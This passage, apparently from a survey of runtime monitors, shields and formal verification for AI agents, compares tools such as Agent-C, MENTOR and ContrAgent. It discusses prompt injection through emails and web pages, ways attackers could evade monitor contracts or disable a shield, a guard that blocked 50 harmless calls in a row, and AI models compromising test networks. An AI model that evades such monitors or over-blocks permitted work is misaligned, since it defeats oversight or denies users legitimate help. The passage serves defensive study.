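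In the video game Seaquest, a submarine must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. The specification assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it began to use two once 48 units were left. RepairRL kept the oxygen rule and dropped two of the rescue goals. It never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average, while a fixed shield based on the original assumption failed every time. A shield that used the repaired specification from the start scored 76, but each method had only five training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

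Pausing the agent is easy in a simulation, but in a real mine the water would keep rising during the pause. Each repair also allows for only the behaviour that triggered it and whatever else the new rule includes. If the submarine began to use three units of oxygen per step, RepairRL would need another repair, which might come too late for the submarine to reach the surface.

The repaired specification can also depend on an assumption that no checker can test. The team added the goal that high water is always eventually cleared. This goal is unrealizable if methane never goes away, so they assumed that methane is absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. Because this is a liveness assumption, the checker can only warn when no such gap has appeared for a long time.

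### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. Many of the rules they must follow concern the sequence of calls, such as "confirm the customer's identity before showing an order". Several recent systems place a checker between the agent and its tools. None of these systems assumes that the language model will follow the rules, but they differ in what they assume about the tools, users and documents it deals with.

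*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which permits a call if some continuation of the session would satisfy all the rules. Early work on synthesis used this same satisfiability test in place of realizability. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens, but may close a file only after a manager approves. Agent-C lets it open the file immediately, because the manager might approve. If the manager refuses, the agent cannot close the file without breaking a rule. A checker that treated the manager as an adversary would require approval before the agent opened the file.

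This weakness does not affect rules like the identity check, because the agent can always comply by not making the call. In tests on retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools. If someone edits an order between the check and the refund, Agent-C may approve a refund that breaks the rules.

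*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a company manual into LTL and then into a game where the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. It uses this game to compute which calls are unsafe and which make progress. Its shield suggests a permitted call when it blocks one.

This game assumes the environment is not fully hostile. A call counts as safe if a compliant way to finish the task still exists, even if the booking site could refuse every attempt. If the site did refuse every attempt, the agent would have a duty it could never fulfil, so the shield lets it stop with unfinished duties after a set number of calls, 25 in one benchmark. The shield also uses a second language model to interpret free-text results, so a misleading text could make the shield apply the wrong rule.

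Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds at a task in all of five attempts. On a banking benchmark, the shield raised this figure from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 and from 37% to 80% for Qwen3. On retail tasks, it raised the figure for GPT-5.4 mini from 21% to 40%. The shield's suggestions matter because agents often repeat a blocked call when nothing indicates what to do instead. In one run, the rival guard DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated them as requiring the user's confirmation. A guard can thus restrict an agent too much through a simple error, without any worst-case reasoning.

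*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, in which the designer states the assumptions about the environment explicitly. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorized limit. ContrAgent monitors the assumption and the requirement separately, so it can report whether the environment or the agent was at fault. It can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

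On customer-service tasks in seven domains, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that agents refused from 32% to 98%, while the completion rate for permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. With a guard that used a second language model to judge every call, agents also refused 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones.

The team also replayed recorded attacks that had planted instructions in emails or web pages. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. But a replay cannot show how attackers would adapt to the contracts. In 18% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values, which an attacker who knew the contracts could bring about deliberately.

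*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from an agent's past behaviour instead of assuming an adversary. It learns a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, from records of that behaviour. A monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left fewer tasks completed. The probability estimates are reliable only if future runs resemble past ones, which an attacker can prevent.

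All these monitors also depend on what the system records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded sessions and concludes that what the system records matters as much as what the specification language can express. For example, if the log does not record where an email address came from, no monitor can determine whether the user supplied it or an attacker planted it.

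### World models in guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers who work on verified AI face the same choice on a larger scale. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) point out that designers may not know which agents or variables the environment contains. The traditional remedy is to let the environment do anything, but this produces many reports of failures that could never happen. They recommend learning models from data, representing uncertainty with probabilities, and working out which assumptions the system needs, which should be as weak as possible and easy to monitor with the system's own sensors.

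*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model should allow for both known probabilities and uncertainty about what the probabilities are, much as robust decision processes do.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a formal safety proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Dickson doubts that anyone can model biological or social systems precisely enough to prove that an AI system will cause no serious harm.

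Supporters can reply that the model need not be precise. The water tank's shield, for example, needs only a range for the inflow. The disagreement is about whether a set of possible worlds can be large enough to include the real one and still small enough for a useful system to be safe in all of them. Such a set is plausible for a water tank, but nobody has yet produced one for an AI system that advises millions of people.

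### Attackers who can find the worst case

Statistical models work well when failures require an unlikely coincidence. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, each with a 50% chance of happening by accident. All 32 would happen by accident about once in four billion tries, but an attacker who knows the steps can carry them out deliberately.

AI systems are making such attackers cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. In December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its most difficult network in every completed run. This network was hardened, and the institute had not planted any way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

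Attacking real products is harder. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges it succeeded 39% of the time, up from 17%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

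AISI's results weaken the argument that a worst case is too rare to matter. If finding a chain of flaws costs a few hundred dollars, past frequencies are a poor guide to how often someone will exploit it. The results do not show that these models could defeat a well-defended company. AISI notes that its test networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and in the December test the models also had their safeguards off and extra access because of a setup error.

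A designer can treat only part of the environment as hostile by using a mixed game, in which an adversary controls every input that an attacker could reach, including web pages, emails and sensor readings sent over a network. Chance controls the weather, because an attacker cannot make it rain, though a patient one can wait until it rains to act.

More capable attackers are a reason to assume a stronger adversary, but also to put less trust in any guarantee that leaves out the computer the system runs on. An attacker may use a newly discovered software flaw to do something that the game does not include, such as disabling the shield, and a proof that covers every sequence of inputs then no longer applies.

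### Safety in every environment, progress under assumptions

One answer to these objections is to assume different adversaries for different requirements. The safety rule $S$ must hold in every environment, while the progress goal $P$ must hold only under an assumption $A$:

$$S \wedge (A \to P)$$

If the designer wrote $A \to (S \wedge P)$ instead, a broken assumption would also release the agent from the safety rule. With the first formula, a travel agent must never exceed its budget, whatever airlines and websites do, but it has to book a trip only if the booking site eventually works. This avoids much of the timidity, because the agent can rely on the site for progress without relying on it for safety.

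It may still be impossible to guarantee safety in every environment, in which case the designer has to weaken the rule or add a safety assumption. A monitor can detect a violation of that assumption only after it happens. Suppose a fault raises the water tank's inflow to 5 litres per second, and an emergency valve needs two seconds to close after the first second of excess flow. Fifteen litres could enter in that time, so the level must be below 85 litres when the fault begins, but the ordinary shield permits higher levels. Even the larger reserve is enough only if no fault causes a faster inflow.

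A monitor can test a progress assumption only if the assumption includes a deadline. For example, if the designer assumes that the site will work within 24 hours, the agent can report failure once that time has passed. The agent will sometimes give up on a site that would have recovered an hour later, but it won't wait forever.

The layered answer works best for agents that can stop safely. A travel agent that receives suspicious data can decline to book, and the worst result is a missed trip. A mine pump cannot avoid harm by shutting down. An attacker who sends false methane readings can use the safety rule to keep the pump off until the mine floods. Flooding is also a safety problem, and no controller can prevent both dangers if real methane and high water may last indefinitely. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority. RepairRL, for example, puts preventing an explosion ahead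 of pumping out the water.
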